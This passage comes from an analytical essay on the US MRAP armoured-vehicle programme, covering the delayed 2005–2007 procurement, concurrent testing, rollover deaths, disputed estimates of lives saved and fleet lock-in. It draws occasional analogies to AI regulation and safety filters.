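Casualties put pressure on the Pentagon throughout, but some of the steps towards the MRAP order had publicity as their immediate cause.

Congress first intervened mainly in response to casualties. At a hearing on 21 April 2004, Hunter said he and his staff had built a usable armoured Humvee with help from the hardware chain Home Depot. He demanded to know why the Army, while taking substantial casualties, had left both up-armoured Humvees and armour kits out of its 2005 budget and listed them as "unfunded".

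A public outcry then sped up the retrofit. In December 2004 a soldier in Kuwait complained to Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, that troops had to improvise their own armour. Rumsfeld answered that you go to war with the army you have, and called the shortage a "problem of physics". Members of Congress and the public were furious, and manufacturers said they could build more. Within a week Rumsfeld had made armour for Humvees a priority, and officials promised to end the shortage within six months, at a cost of more than $4 billion. They already knew about the shortage, since in September the Army had been about a third short of the up-armoured Humvees it needed. The outcry did not speed up the MRAP, and the Marines' request of February 2005 lapsed a few months later.

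The Marine commander in western Iraq sent the requests of May and July 2006 through official channels because bombs were causing casualties among his troops. In October the regional headquarters, Central Command, combined them into one urgent request for all the services, and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approved it. The Marine Corps Systems Command invited bids on 9 November, and a programme office opened on 6 December. The resulting order was for 1,185 vehicles, enough for a small part of the force.

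By then the Pentagon was already buying similar vehicles for the Iraqi army. In *MRAP*, a Senate speech, Biden (2007) put into the record a USA Today investigation of the purchase. A contract dating from May 2006 covered vehicles almost identical to those American commanders wanted, and the first arrived about 90 days later. By spring 2007 the Iraqis had 400. GAO's delivery figures imply that the new American programme had received about 80 by the end of April, not counting the Cougars and Buffalos that bomb-disposal teams and engineers already had.

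In early 2007, rising deaths, the Marine Corps and the Senate all added to the pressure for MRAPs. Joseph Biden, then a senator, counted 309 Americans killed by IEDs in the first half of the year, a monthly rate about twice the average since the invasion. In March General James Conway, the new head of the Marine Corps, called the MRAP his most important unmet need. According to Stars and Stripes (2007), he felt a "moral imperative" to put every Marine in one, and the Corps ordered 3,700. The Army, about three times as large, asked for 2,500. Gates recalls in his memoir, as quoted by Breaking Defense (2014), that the Senate voted 98 to 0 on 28 March to add $1.5 billion for MRAPs.

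Robert Gates had replaced Rumsfeld in December 2006. He told Vanden Brook (2011, *Gates*) that he began to push for MRAPs after reading in USA Today that no Marine had died in 300 attacks on them in Iraq. "Nothing was happening," he said. In a letter to the services, which UPI (2007) dates to 2 May, he gave the MRAP top priority and told them to identify every option for speeding up production and use each one wherever feasible.

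People disagree about who deserves the credit. According to Newsweek (2014), Franz Gayl, the Marine Corps adviser who had criticised the staff at Quantico, believed that Biden and Senator Christopher Bond moved first and pressed Gates to go faster. The dates partly support Gayl, because the Senate voted five weeks before Gates wrote his letter. But senators could only offer money, and the services still had to want the vehicles.

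The offer may have mattered most because it removed an excuse. Biden told the Senate that many military leaders had expected Congress to refuse to pay for both MRAPs and better armoured Humvees. He said he could not think of any wartime funding request that Congress had denied.

Gates's order was therefore a response to both casualties and publicity, although, unusually, the article that caught his attention was about people who had survived. No single explosion changed the policy. Four years of deaths had made the danger obvious, but Gates acted because published evidence from combat showed that the remedy worked and because, as a new secretary, he had no earlier choice to defend. The USA Today investigation that Biden put into the record appeared on 16 July, too late to have caused the order, although it helped Biden argue for more money.

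After the order, the number of MRAPs planned rose sharply. Gates sent the Army's acting secretary a memo contrasting the Army's plans with those of the Marines, and within two weeks UPI reported that the Army would ask for nearly 18,000 MRAPs. On 28 June, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007), the Joint Requirements Oversight Council endorsed replacing every Humvee in Iraq, which could have taken more than 23,000 vehicles. Three weeks later Biden complained that the council had still not formally approved the Army's request. By September the council had approved a total of 15,374, thirteen times the number in the programme it had approved the year before.

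### The crash programme

Because the managers insisted on proven technology and few requirements, the MRAP lacked some useful features. At a February 2008 hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request on Overview for the United States Marine Corps* (2009), Representative Joe Sestak asked why a sensor that located snipers could not pass its data automatically to the vehicle's gun or to other vehicles. Brigadier General Michael Brogan, who ran the programme, replied that the MRAP was mainly an off-the-shelf system and that the Marines had bought what was available. A connected vehicle would have been more useful, but designing one would have taken time.

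The next choice was to have suppliers compete, unlike in the earlier, smaller purchases. In March 2005 the Marine Corps Systems Command had wanted several companies to compete for an order of 122 vehicles for bomb-disposal teams, and had wanted to test each design with explosives. Officials at the Pentagon's office for urgent purchases resisted because their emergency powers to spend up to $100 million required a single supplier. The Systems Command gave in and bought from Force Protection, on the grounds that no one else could deliver quickly enough. Skipping the competition to save time left the Marines dependent on one small factory, and the Inspector General found that the company repeatedly missed its delivery dates.

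In January 2007 the Systems Command instead signed contracts with nine companies, each for up to 4,100 vehicles a year, starting with a few for testing. One company could not deliver its test vehicles on time, and another's did not meet the minimum requirements. The command ordered a further 395 vehicles from five of the remaining seven companies, and later placed orders with the other two. Five suppliers ended up with almost all the work. Of the 14,173 vehicles on order by July 2008, Navistar was to build 5,214, the largest share, and Force Protection 3,150.

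Materials were the next constraint. On 1 June 2007 Gates gave the programme a DX rating, which *Gates Approves DX Rating for MRAP* (Rutherford, 2007) describes as priority for critical resources such as tyres and steel. Suppliers had to accept and fill DX-rated orders before others. The Secretary of the Army waived a rule that armour plate had to come from steel melted and rolled in the United States or Canada, and the Pentagon paid to expand steel and tyre production. Officials at four of the companies told GAO that their firms had invested heavily with their own money, sometimes buying steel before they had orders.

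Deliveries rose from 10 vehicles in February 2007 to 314 in September and 1,189 in December. The government then had to install radios, jammers and other equipment before each truck was ready for combat, and it did most of this work at a naval centre in Charleston, South Carolina. The services used different radios and the manufacturers used different layouts, so workers had to learn 27 major configurations. In one company's trucks, they had to remove the communications rack, rotate it 90 degrees and reinstall it before the equipment would fit.

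The U.S. Army's *Gates Urges Faster Production of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* reports that when Gates learned it took 30 days to fit out a vehicle and another 30 to ship it, he told industry officials this was not acceptable. By March 2008 the centre was processing 276 vehicles a week in under ten days each, and installation took less than two days.

The boldest decision was to build the vehicles while testing them. Pentagon policy normally requires full testing before troops receive a weapon. The Navy's head of acquisition told the programme's managers to move as fast as possible without skipping any mandatory step, so they ran the steps at the same time. The first phase of testing, which began in March 2007, included explosions, driving tests and a limited trial by users. In the second, testers checked for the full level of blast protection that the Pentagon wanted and drove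 the vehicles further, with their equipment installed. The third covered newer threats, hazards such as lightning, and 12,000 miles of driving per vehicle. Operational testing, in which troops carry out realistic missions, began only in the last quarter of 2007. By then the Marine Corps had ordered thousands of vehicles, and it ordered thousands more before the tests ended in June 2008.

The managers took a calculated risk. The explosive tests came early, so they learned first about blast protection, which mattered most, and the V-shaped hull had already been in use for decades. They took a chance on brakes, suspension, visibility and spare parts, where a fault was less likely to kill the crew and easier to repair later. The approach would have been much harder to defend if nobody had known whether the hull worked.

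*Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan, 2009) gives the dates for most of the response lag. The last row comes from Lamb and colleagues.

| Stage | Date | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| Marines in Iraq request 1,169 MRAPs | February 2005 | 0 |
| First contract of the programme | November 2006 | 21 |
| First deliveries | February 2007 | 24 |
| Initial operational capability | October 2007 | about 33 |
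| 10,000 MRAPs in Iraq | December 2008 | 46 |

Initial operational capability is the point at which the first units have a new system and can use and maintain it. Nearly two-thirds of the 33 months passed before anyone signed a contract, and the first deliveries came only three months later. Reaching initial capability took five months from Gates's letter, which is a measure of how well the Pentagon carried out a decision. It took more than thirteen years from the Army engineers' June 1994 report on Somalia, a count that reflects how long the Pentagon took to make that decision.

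In Government Executive's *Gates* (2009), the defence secretary describes the MRAP as the first major defence programme since the Second World War to go from concept to full-scale production in less than a year. But the concept was hardly new. The Army had bought one Buffalo for testing in 2000, another in 2001 and ten for emergencies in September 2002. Lamb and colleagues argue that these small purchases had prepared the acquisition system to move quickly. Sullivan thinks the biggest difference between the MRAP and ordinary programmes was that existing technology could meet its requirements, and that other programmes could set their requirements the same way. However, not every programme could also have the MRAP's top priority and almost unlimited money.

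The Pentagon could move fast in 2007 because engineers elsewhere had invented the remedy long before and proved it in war. A regulator who waits for an AI system to do harm before tightening the rules can hope to move as fast only if somebody has already built and tested the safeguard that the new rule would require.

### What haste left unsolved

The Army's evaluators rated all six versions of the MRAP survivable in combat, but effective and suitable only with limitations. The limitations included size, weight, mobility, the crew's restricted view and shortfalls in logistics. Every manufacturer's vehicles had problems with reliability, handling and safety. Two companies delivered 110 vehicles that met their contracts but performed so poorly in the first tests that the Pentagon never sent them to the troops. GAO warned that because production had run ahead of testing, each design change could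 mean modifying thousands of vehicles the services already had.

Rollovers were the most dangerous of these problems. CBS News' *Normal Driving A Risk For Military Trucks* reports at least 66 accidents between November 2007 and June 2008, nearly 40 of them rollovers. In the first fatal rollover, on 23 April 2008, a 19-ton MRAP was turning at five miles an hour beside an irrigation canal north of Baghdad when the dirt shoulder gave way. The truck slid on its side into ten feet of water, and two of the six soldiers inside drowned. The blast protection hindered the rescue, because rescuers could not pry off the inch-thick windscreen or open the armoured door.

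MRAPs were prone to rolling over because, as Brogan explained, raising the hull to protect the crew meant giving up a low centre of gravity. *Prevention of Injury in Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Accidents* (Pakulski, Johnson and colleagues, 2013), a study for the Army's medical research laboratory, gives the fullest record of MRAP accidents. Of 420 accidents between November 2007 and August 2009, 178 involved a rollover, and the rollovers injured 215 people. In a separate set of 130 Army accidents up to June 2009, all nine deaths came from rollovers, five of them by drowning. Heavy hatches, hoods and doors were the most common primary cause of accidents with injuries, but they killed nobody. Neither set includes distance driven, so the figures do not show how much more often MRAPs rolled over than up-armoured Humvees.

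The services changed how troops used the vehicle because no bolt-on part could lower its centre of gravity without undoing the protection. DVIDS's *Officials Strive to Reduce Preventable MRAP Accidents* describes restrictions on speed and terrain, and training for soft road shoulders, corners and canals. In a safety alert after the drownings, the Army also told crews to wear seat belts and practise getting out of an overturned vehicle. Such measures are quick and cheap, but they work only if tired drivers on unfamiliar roads remember them.

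The MRAP's poor mobility led to a new, lighter vehicle, the M-ATV. Soldiers in an earlier survey of more than 300 were satisfied with the MRAP overall and thought it well suited to convoys, clearing roads and raids, but poorly suited to patrols in cramped city streets and long stretches of off-road driving. Afghanistan has few good roads, so the Pentagon began sending 6,600 M-ATVs there in 2009. Defense News' *30 Years* praises the Pentagon for buying a good vehicle at once and improving it later. That is fair, although the troops in Afghanistan had to make do with the first version in the meantime.

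Using several suppliers had sped up production, but it slowed maintenance because each design had its own parts and procedures. The Army alone was to have more than 10,000 vehicles from five manufacturers. The original plan had assumed a small fleet with a short life, so it relied on contractors, with one company representative for every ten vehicles. That was impractical for 15,000 trucks, and the services had to train their own mechanics on several designs while the vehicles were in combat. Blakeman and colleagues conclude that the programme accepted harder maintenance and higher long-term costs in exchange for speed.

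Nobody knew what the long-term cost would be. In 2008 the Pentagon put the upper limit for development and production at almost $29 billion, and it now expected the vehicles to last 15 years. GAO noted that development and production usually account for only about 28 per cent of a weapon's lifetime cost. At that ratio, the total could have exceeded $100 billion. This figure is better read as a measure of the uncertainty than as a forecast, because the ratio comes from ordinary programmes and the Pentagon later gave many MRAPs away. Most of the money came from emergency war funding, which Congress examined less closely than the regular budget. That helped the programme move quickly, but it also let the services put off deciding how to pay to keep the vehicles running.

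The MRAP soon needed retrofits of its own. The first models were required to withstand mines, ordinary IEDs, small arms and rocket-propelled grenades, but explosively formed penetrators could still get through their sides. According to Biden, armour that could stop penetrators already existed for other vehicles but was too heavy for the MRAP. In December 2007 the Pentagon ordered test vehicles for a stronger model, the MRAP II. Deliveries of the original trucks were due to continue until November 2008, but by the middle of that year engineers were working on extra armour for them. GAO warned that the added weight could reduce the vehicles' performance in other ways.

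## What the delay cost and what the heavier vehicles achieved

The MRAP's rollovers, repairs and price would matter little if it had saved as many lives as Pentagon officials said. Hardly anyone disputes that soldiers whose vehicle hits a bomb are better off in an MRAP than in an up-armoured Humvee, but it is much harder to work out how many more soldiers survived because the military bought MRAPs.

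### Survival in a single attack

In December 2008 the Department of Defense Inspector General reported that a Marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in an MRAP than in an up-armoured Humvee. Lamb (2017), in *Tell-Tale MRAPS*, gives a similar comparison for 2008, when 6 per cent of troops in MRAPs became casualties, against 22 per cent in up-armoured Humvees. According to the Daily Herald, by early 2008 roadside bombs had killed only four Americans in MRAPs, three of them in older models.

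Officials later gave higher figures. Gates told Vanden Brook in 2011 that MRAPs were ten times safer. Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* reports that Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, said in 2012 that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in Humvees. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* puts the number at 17. These figures don't necessarily contradict the Inspector General's, because a vehicle can reduce deaths more than it reduces injuries.

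Estimates of the total number of lives saved are much less reliable. In 2011 the Pentagon's MRAP programme office estimated that the vehicles had saved up to 40,000 lives, 10,000 in Iraq and 30,000 in Afghanistan. It kept the method secret, but Vanden Brook reports that it used the number of attacks and of troops in each vehicle. By June 2011, 5,979 American service members had died in the two wars, so the estimate implied that the toll without MRAPs would have been nearly eight times as high. Michael O'Hanlon, a military analyst at the Brookings Institution, said the number seemed high but that even 3,000 lives would have justified the vehicles.

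A year later the Pentagon reduced its estimate of the lives MRAPs had saved in Afghanistan to somewhat more than 2,000. A senior official admitted that the earlier figure was too high, according to USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*. Gates responded that nobody could determine the number, but that he had no doubt it was in the thousands.

An estimate of this kind overstates the lives saved if it counts everyone who survives an attack in an MRAP, because most of them would have survived in a Humvee too. If Lamb's rates are shares of the people aboard vehicles that bombs hit, then of every 100 people, 22 would have been casualties in up-armoured Humvees and 6 in MRAPs. The MRAP would have spared 16 people, while 78 would have been unharmed in either vehicle. Most of the 16 would have been wounded, not killed. Only about 8 per cent of the Army's casualties in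 Iraq were deaths in action, and at that ratio the MRAP would have saved one or two lives per 100 people aboard. Bombs that hit vehicles may well have killed a larger share of their victims, but the number of lives saved would still be far below 100.

In March 2011, a bomb estimated at 250 pounds threw a 20-ton MRAP at least ten feet forward in eastern Afghanistan. All seven people aboard survived, including the journalist who describes the attack in Breaking Defense, and few of them would probably have survived in a Humvee. It would be a mistake to assume that the MRAP made as much difference in every attack. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted every dangerous request its filter blocks as a harm prevented, because many of those requests would have led to nothing.

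Another weakness of comparing attacks is that it takes their number and kind as given. Kniesner, Leeth and Sullivan (2013), in *Evaluating the Tradeoffs Between Dollars Spent and Lives Saved in Military Settings*, compare the problem to seat belts. A belt makes a crash less deadly, but it may also encourage people to drive faster and so crash more often. Similarly, soldiers in safer vehicles may take more risks, and insurgents may choose other targets. To include such effects, researchers have to count all of a unit's deaths, wherever they happened, and see whether they fall when the unit's vehicles change.

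### What happened to whole battalions

Two economists, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), assessed the cost-effectiveness of armoured vehicles for the Army in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*. (Ryan Sullivan is not the GAO official of the same surname.) Security rules required them to call the vehicles Types 1, 2 and 3 and the country Theater A. Their 2010 slides, *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*, had already named Iraq and called the vehicles light, medium and heavy. The light ones cost about as much as a basic Humvee. In 2012 articles for Foreign Affairs, they identified the medium ones as factory-armoured Humvees and the heavy ones as MRAPs.

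Their data cover 71 months, which Breaking Defense dates from May 2004 to March 2010. Each observation is one battalion in one month, and there are 3,673 observations from 424 units, about a fifth of the Army's battalions in Iraq. For each battalion they knew roughly how many vehicles of each type it had, how far it drove them, and how many soldiers it lost. In simplified form, their equation is:

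deaths = a × medium + b × heavy + c × all three types + controls + error

The equation holds the total number of vehicles constant, so adding a medium vehicle means removing a light one. So *a* measures the effect of replacing a light vehicle with a medium one, *b* the effect of replacing a light one with a heavy one, and *b* minus *a* the effect of replacing a medium one with a heavy one.

Rohlfs and Sullivan ran seven versions of the equation. The simplest had no controls. Others controlled for the battalion's tanks and trucks, the number of troops, and their age, rank and deployment experience. The fullest versions added fixed effects, which are separate constants that absorb whatever is peculiar to each group. A fixed effect for each battalion means the equation compares that battalion's months with one another, before and after its vehicles changed. A fixed effect for each province in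 each month removes anything that made a particular place and time, such as Baghdad in June 2007, dangerous for every battalion there.

They prefer the three versions with battalion fixed effects, because the share of vehicles that the Army's data collectors recorded varied between battalions but was roughly constant within each one. The table gives the range of results from those three versions, as the change in monthly deaths per 100 vehicles replaced.

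| Type of unit | Medium instead of light | Heavy instead of medium |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 0.08 to 0.43 fewer | 0.01 fewer to 0.15 more |
| Armoured and cavalry | 0.02 fewer to 0.21 more | 0.05 to 0.09 more |
| Administrative and support | 0.06 to 0.12 more | 0 to 0.09 fewer |
| Other (artillery, engineers, military police, ordnance) | 0.15 to 0.28 fewer | 0.01 to 0.08 fewer |
| Needed to justify the cost | 0.075 fewer | 0.161 fewer |

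Medium armour seems to have saved lives in infantry units. The cost per life saved was $1.1 million, $1.8 million and $9.1 million in the three preferred versions of the estimate, two of which are well below the $7.5 million that Rohlfs and Sullivan accepted as worthwhile. The four simpler versions gave $13 million to $25 million, so the favourable result depends on accepting the battalion fixed effects, though there are good reasons to do so. Rohlfs and Sullivan put the benefit at one life saved for every seven medium vehicles in one of the Foreign Affairs essays, quoted in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*. This figure follows from the two largest estimates, of about 0.4 lives a month per 100 vehicles, or roughly 14 lives over three years. The gains were greatest in the province around Baghdad and in battalions that drove a lot.

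Replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones did not appreciably change the number of deaths. For infantry, the average estimate across all seven versions of the analysis was 0.017 more deaths a month per 100 vehicles, and the median was 0.002 fewer. The heavy vehicles were also not cost-effective when Rohlfs and Sullivan looked separately at Baghdad, the other provinces, and the more and less active battalions.

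The apparent rise in deaths in armoured and cavalry units is odd. Rohlfs and Sullivan suggest that once these units had better wheeled vehicles, they left their tanks and other tracked vehicles behind more often and so travelled with less protection.

All these estimates are imprecise. Based on the study's averages, the infantry battalions in the sample suffered only about 40 deaths, and the whole sample about 130. The sampled battalions contained about a fifth of the Army's troops in Iraq but appear to account for only about a twentieth of its deaths there. Either they were unusually safe or the records failed to link many deaths to them. If deaths were missing evenly, the true effects would be about four times as large as the estimates. Medium armour would then have saved more lives than the study suggests, but the difference between medium and heavy vehicles would still be close to zero.

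### How many lives the heavy vehicles had to save

The $7.5 million is a "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from the risks people accept for money. Kniesner and colleagues explain it with two jobs, identical except that one carries an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year and pays $80 more. If 100,000 workers each give up $80 to avoid that risk, they give up $8 million in total and one fewer of them dies. The figure helps a government with a limited budget compare ways of saving lives, but it does not put a price on a particular soldier.

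Rohlfs and Sullivan put the cost of a vehicle over three years in Iraq, including transport, fuel and maintenance, at $780,000 for a heavy one and $345,000 for a medium one. At $7.5 million per life saved, the heavy vehicles had to save one life for about every 17 the Army bought to justify the extra $435,000 each. The Army replaced about 9,000 medium vehicles, so the heavy ones had to save about 520 lives over three years to break even, or between 14 and 15 a month. Over the whole 71 months, the Army lost an average of 34 soldiers a month in Iraq from all causes, so the heavy vehicles would have had to prevent more than two-fifths of the deaths in an average month.

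The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Heavy vehicles per life saved | Lives needed for 9,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Rohlfs and Sullivan's figures | 17 | 520 |
| $4 million per life | 9 | 980 |
| $10 million per life | 23 | 390 |
| $1.4 million to buy each heavy vehicle | 6 | 1,480 |
| Eight injuries prevented with each death | 43 | 210 |

The $4 million and $10 million values are the ends of the range that Kniesner and colleagues consider likely. The fourth row replaces Rohlfs and Sullivan's purchase price of about $600,000 with a cost per MRAP derived from GAO's procurement figures. The last row counts an injury as 18.9 per cent of a death, as Rohlfs and Sullivan do, and assumes that the heavy vehicles prevented injuries and deaths in the same ratio as the Army suffered them.

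That row bears on Lamb's objection that the study ignores the wounded. He also argues that replacing a vehicle full of experienced soldiers costs more than an MRAP. Rohlfs and Sullivan did estimate the effect on injuries, and Kniesner and colleagues report that the heavy vehicles did not appreciably reduce injuries either. But Lamb is right that the main test counts only deaths. If MRAPs did spare many soldiers from injury, the Army would have needed to save less than half as many lives to justify buying them.

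### The argument with Franz Gayl

Gayl (2013), the Marine Corps adviser who had criticised the staff at Quantico, argues that the whole approach was wrong. He objects that the two economists did not examine what killed each soldier, which vehicle the soldier was in, or how well the vehicles withstood attacks. He would instead compare casualty reports attack by attack. He also objects that they looked for harmful changes in soldiers' behaviour and discounted helpful ones.

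In their reply, *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) agree that an MRAP is safer once a bomb goes off, and say that security reviewers barred them from citing the research on this. They argue that attack reports can't show whether insurgents shifted their attacks from MRAPs to soldiers on foot, or whether troops in safer vehicles took more risks. They had also heard that drivers avoided some dirt roads and bridges because MRAPs were so heavy.

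These changes are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The road and bridge stories are anecdotes, and the shift by insurgents is a conjecture. Rohlfs and Sullivan say they have strong evidence that armoured and cavalry units used tanks less after receiving heavy vehicles, but the mileage figures in their 2011 paper only partly support this. A unit drove its tracked vehicles about 62 fewer miles a month for each light vehicle it replaced with a medium one. For each light vehicle it replaced with a heavy one, the drop was 43 miles in one version and 9 in the other, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Units that moved from medium to heavy vehicles therefore seem, if anything, to have used tanks more.

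Gayl also believed that the Army already had perhaps more than 350 heavy vehicles in Iraq in month 42, when its count shows none. Rohlfs and Sullivan concede that the Army's tracking system missed some. But the Army's fleet later reached 8,500, so a few hundred early vehicles are unlikely to change the result much.

His best point, which he made to Breaking Defense, is that MRAPs led insurgents to attack less often, use up their stocks of bombs faster and expose themselves more while preparing attacks. Rohlfs and Sullivan reply that their fixed effects for each month account for changes in the war as a whole. That is a good answer to the charge that they ignored the 2007 increase in American troops, but a poor answer to this point. If MRAPs discouraged attacks across Iraq, battalions without them benefited too, and the fixed effects would remove that benefit from the comparison. The 2011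 paper acknowledges that its estimates leave out any reduction in the number of attacks. The comparison could also make MRAPs look better than they were, if insurgents avoided battalions with MRAPs and attacked their neighbours instead.

The Pentagon replied to the economists that classified data proved the vehicles' worth in Afghanistan, but outsiders cannot check that data. Still, Rohlfs and Sullivan accept that their results apply only to the Army in Iraq during those 71 months. They did not study Afghanistan or the Marines in western Iraq who had asked for MRAPs in 2005.

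### Arriving after the worst fighting

The timing affects the result more than any of Gayl's objections do. The Army's casualties in Iraq peaked in June 2007 and then fell quickly. Heavy vehicles appear in the Army's count only after October 2007. There were 423 by January 2008 and 8,500 by May 2009. On average, medium vehicles in the data were in battalions that had casualties on 0.44 days a month, compared with 0.10 days for heavy vehicles, so the heavy vehicles had far fewer deaths to prevent.

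MRAPs therefore can't have caused the initial fall in Army casualties. Gayl's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Case Study* itself gives part of the credit in western Iraq to surveillance equipment and to the "Anbar Awakening", in which Sunni tribes turned against the insurgents. But the small effect of MRAPs in 2008 is weak evidence of what effect they would have had in 2006.

Rohlfs and Sullivan made a rough correction for this by assuming that the heavy vehicles would have prevented four times as many deaths in a typical month of the war as they did in the quiet months when troops had them. Under that assumption, replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones in infantry units would have cost between $1.4 million and $4.1 million per life saved, well within the threshold.

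They offer this only as suggestive evidence, and the estimates are hard to believe. The estimates imply that 100 heavy vehicles would have saved 0.29 to 0.87 more lives a month than 100 medium ones. At that rate, all 9,000 would have saved 26 to 78 soldiers a month, while the Army was losing 34 in an average month. The high end of that range is impossible as an average, and the low end is barely credible.

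A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion with fewer assumptions. Gayl cites a count of 227 Americans killed in Iraq in May and June 2007. To reach the break-even rate of 14 to 15 lives saved a month, 9,000 heavy vehicles would have had to prevent about one in eight of those deaths. That seems easily achievable, given how many died from roadside bombs. The count includes all the services, so the Army's vehicles would have had to prevent a somewhat larger share of Army deaths.

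The same vehicle could thus have been worth buying in 2006 but not in 2008. Rohlfs and Sullivan's result is evidence against buying heavy vehicles for a war that is winding down, but it is not evidence that the Marines were wrong to ask for them in February 2005.

### How many casualties the delay caused

In his case study, quoted by DVIDS, Gayl wrote that "hundreds of deaths and injuries could have been prevented" if mass purchases of MRAPs had begun in 2005. Alongside his claim, the Honolulu Advertiser reported that more than 3,200 Americans had been killed in action in Iraq as of February 2008, 824 of them Marines.

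Gayl's claim covers both deaths and injuries, which makes it easier to accept. The Army had about eight combat injuries for every death. At that ratio, 300 casualties would include about 34 deaths, so the claim could be true even if the delay killed dozens of Marines rather than hundreds.

How many casualties the delay caused also depends on how soon the vehicles could have arrived. Gayl says later production disproved doubts that industry could build 1,169 MRAPs, but this was under the crash programme of 2007. Even an order in early 2005 would probably not have brought any MRAPs to Iraq before 2006, so casualties in 2005 should not be attributed to the delay.

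The benefit would also have depended on how the Marines used the vehicles. They had about 4,000 Humvees in western Iraq, so 1,169 MRAPs would have replaced 29 per cent of them. If bombs had struck all vehicles equally often, and MRAPs had cut casualties in line with Lamb's rates, total casualties in those vehicles would have fallen by about a fifth. The benefit could have been greater because the Marines wanted the MRAPs for their most dangerous work, especially long convoys on the main roads. World Politics Review's *Marines to Pentagon* reports that slow delivery may have raised casualties from IEDs by 50 per cent or more. That would require the 1,169 MRAPs to have carried almost half of the people whom bombs hit, which is possible but optimistic.

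Both calculations assume that insurgents would have gone on attacking as before. They had responded to armoured Humvees by burying larger bombs, and could have tried the same against MRAPs. It would have been easier to let the MRAPs pass and attack something else, since 71 per cent of the fleet was still Humvees. But if they had needed larger bombs, they could not have laid as many.

The cost of the delay also depends on what the Marines were driving. They were receiving M1114s, which are factory-armoured Humvees, from September 2005, so for most of the delay MRAPs would have replaced those rather than unprotected vehicles. Gayl's claim of hundreds of deaths and injuries seems plausible on that comparison, but any figure for deaths alone would be a guess without knowing how many Marines in Humvees were killed or wounded by bombs between 2006 and the arrival of MRAPs.

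The delay in supplying factory-armoured Humvees may well have led to more deaths than the delay in buying MRAPs. The Army already knew it wanted these Humvees and a factory was already building them, but soldiers had to wait for them. In the earliest count that Rohlfs and Sullivan use, only 5,700 of the Army's 18,600 vehicles of these types in Iraq had medium armour. The number with light armour did not peak until the winter of 2005–06, more than two years after Abizaid had called IEDs his main threat, and some were still in use outside bases in 2007. Medium armour is also the improvement for which the study found a clear benefit, at least in infantry units.

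## What makes fielded systems hard to change

Soldiers in Iraq were still driving lightly armoured vehicles in 2007 partly because the Army owned so many of them. A system becomes harder to change as people build factories, budgets and routines around it, an effect known as lock-in. The Humvee's lock-in came from the vehicles already in use, their production line, plans for a better vehicle later, and the habits of the people who used them. AI systems have versions of all four, but some are much weaker than in a vehicle fleet and one is stronger.

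### The Humvee's fleet, factory and successor

The services had about 120,000 Humvees in 2007, and the Congressional Research Service (2009) reported that manufacturers were still building 3,000 to 5,000 a year. At that rate, replacing the whole fleet would take 24 to 40 years, even if every new vehicle were a safer design. Adding armour to the existing Humvees was also much less expensive. Lamb and colleagues put the cost at $14,000 per Humvee and the price of an MRAP at $600,000 or more, so one MRAP cost as much as armour for more than 40 Humvees. Anyone responsible for thousands of vehicles would be tempted to armour them all, although the armour did little against bombs from below.

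The Humvee also had a production line already running. Officials told the Department of Defense Inspector General that this was the Marines' main reason for choosing the M1114. But each order keeps the line open, which makes the same vehicle the quickest choice next time, while makers of the alternative get no practice building theirs.

A production line also gains political defenders. Rudy Yakym, a congressman from Indiana, where AM General has built the Humvee for more than 40 years, told the House Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that funding for the vehicle was his top defence priority (Yakym, 2026, *Written Testimony*). He counted over 1,100 suppliers in 48 states. He also said the new model is safer and more dependable than the existing Humvees, which will be 20 years old on average by 2030. This is a reasonable case for replacing old Humvees, but a weaker case for choosing new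 Humvees over a different vehicle.

In 2005, the prospect of a better vehicle delayed the purchase of MRAPs. According to Lamb and colleagues, after the Marines' safety board discussed MRAPs that March, officials decided to wait for a vehicle that would combine mobility and protection better than either an MRAP or an armoured Humvee. The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV) eventually came closest. In 2010 GAO described the aim as protection comparable to the M-ATV's without any loss of payload or performance, in a vehicle light enough for a helicopter to carry. This required new technology, and GAO expected that each vehicle might cost more than $800,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV)* (2026) dates the first deliveries to Marine units to February 2019, fourteen years after the Marines in Iraq asked for MRAPs.

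An essay in Small Wars Journal goes further and claims that officials designed their objections to MRAPs to protect the JLTV programme. The delay can be explained without that motive, because planners who sincerely expected a better vehicle soon would also have been reluctant to spend a billion dollars on an inferior one. Their mistake was to compare the MRAP with a vehicle that did not exist yet, when the Marines needed something to drive in the meantime.

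Habits are harder to document than orders and budgets, but the services' habits show in what they expected of a vehicle. They wanted equipment that worked equally well in every kind of war and that ships and aircraft could carry. An armoured Humvee met these expectations because it was still a Humvee, with parts and controls that mechanics and drivers already knew. Several months after Gates made the MRAP the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, his subordinates told Congress that the services would put the vehicles into storage, because the service chiefs considered them too large and heavy for mobile expeditionary missions.

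All of these pressures favoured the Humvee in 2005, so we cannot tell from the record how much each one mattered. Some were easier to overcome than others, though. With money and a firm order, the Pentagon had new production lines running within a year, but the services' habits outlasted the war, as the fate of the MRAPs illustrates.

### What happened to the MRAPs

GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2011) reports that by July 2011 the Pentagon had acquired 27,740 MRAPs, worth about $44 billion, and allocated more than 21,000 of them to the Army. The MRAPs, bought as a correction, had themselves become a large fleet. At first the services planned to keep them alongside their Humvees and JLTVs, which would have meant maintaining all three.

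In June 2011 the Army planned to keep 18,259 MRAPs. It would store 10,797 in sets near possible war zones, give 4,727 to units, use 1,989 for training and hold 746 in reserve. Its study put the cost at $2.1 billion over 25 years, or about $4,600 per vehicle per year, but that included only the costs that differed between the two plans the Army was comparing. It also excluded upgrades, and the Army expected to spend $1.6 billion on upgrading just 3,616 vehicles by 2016.

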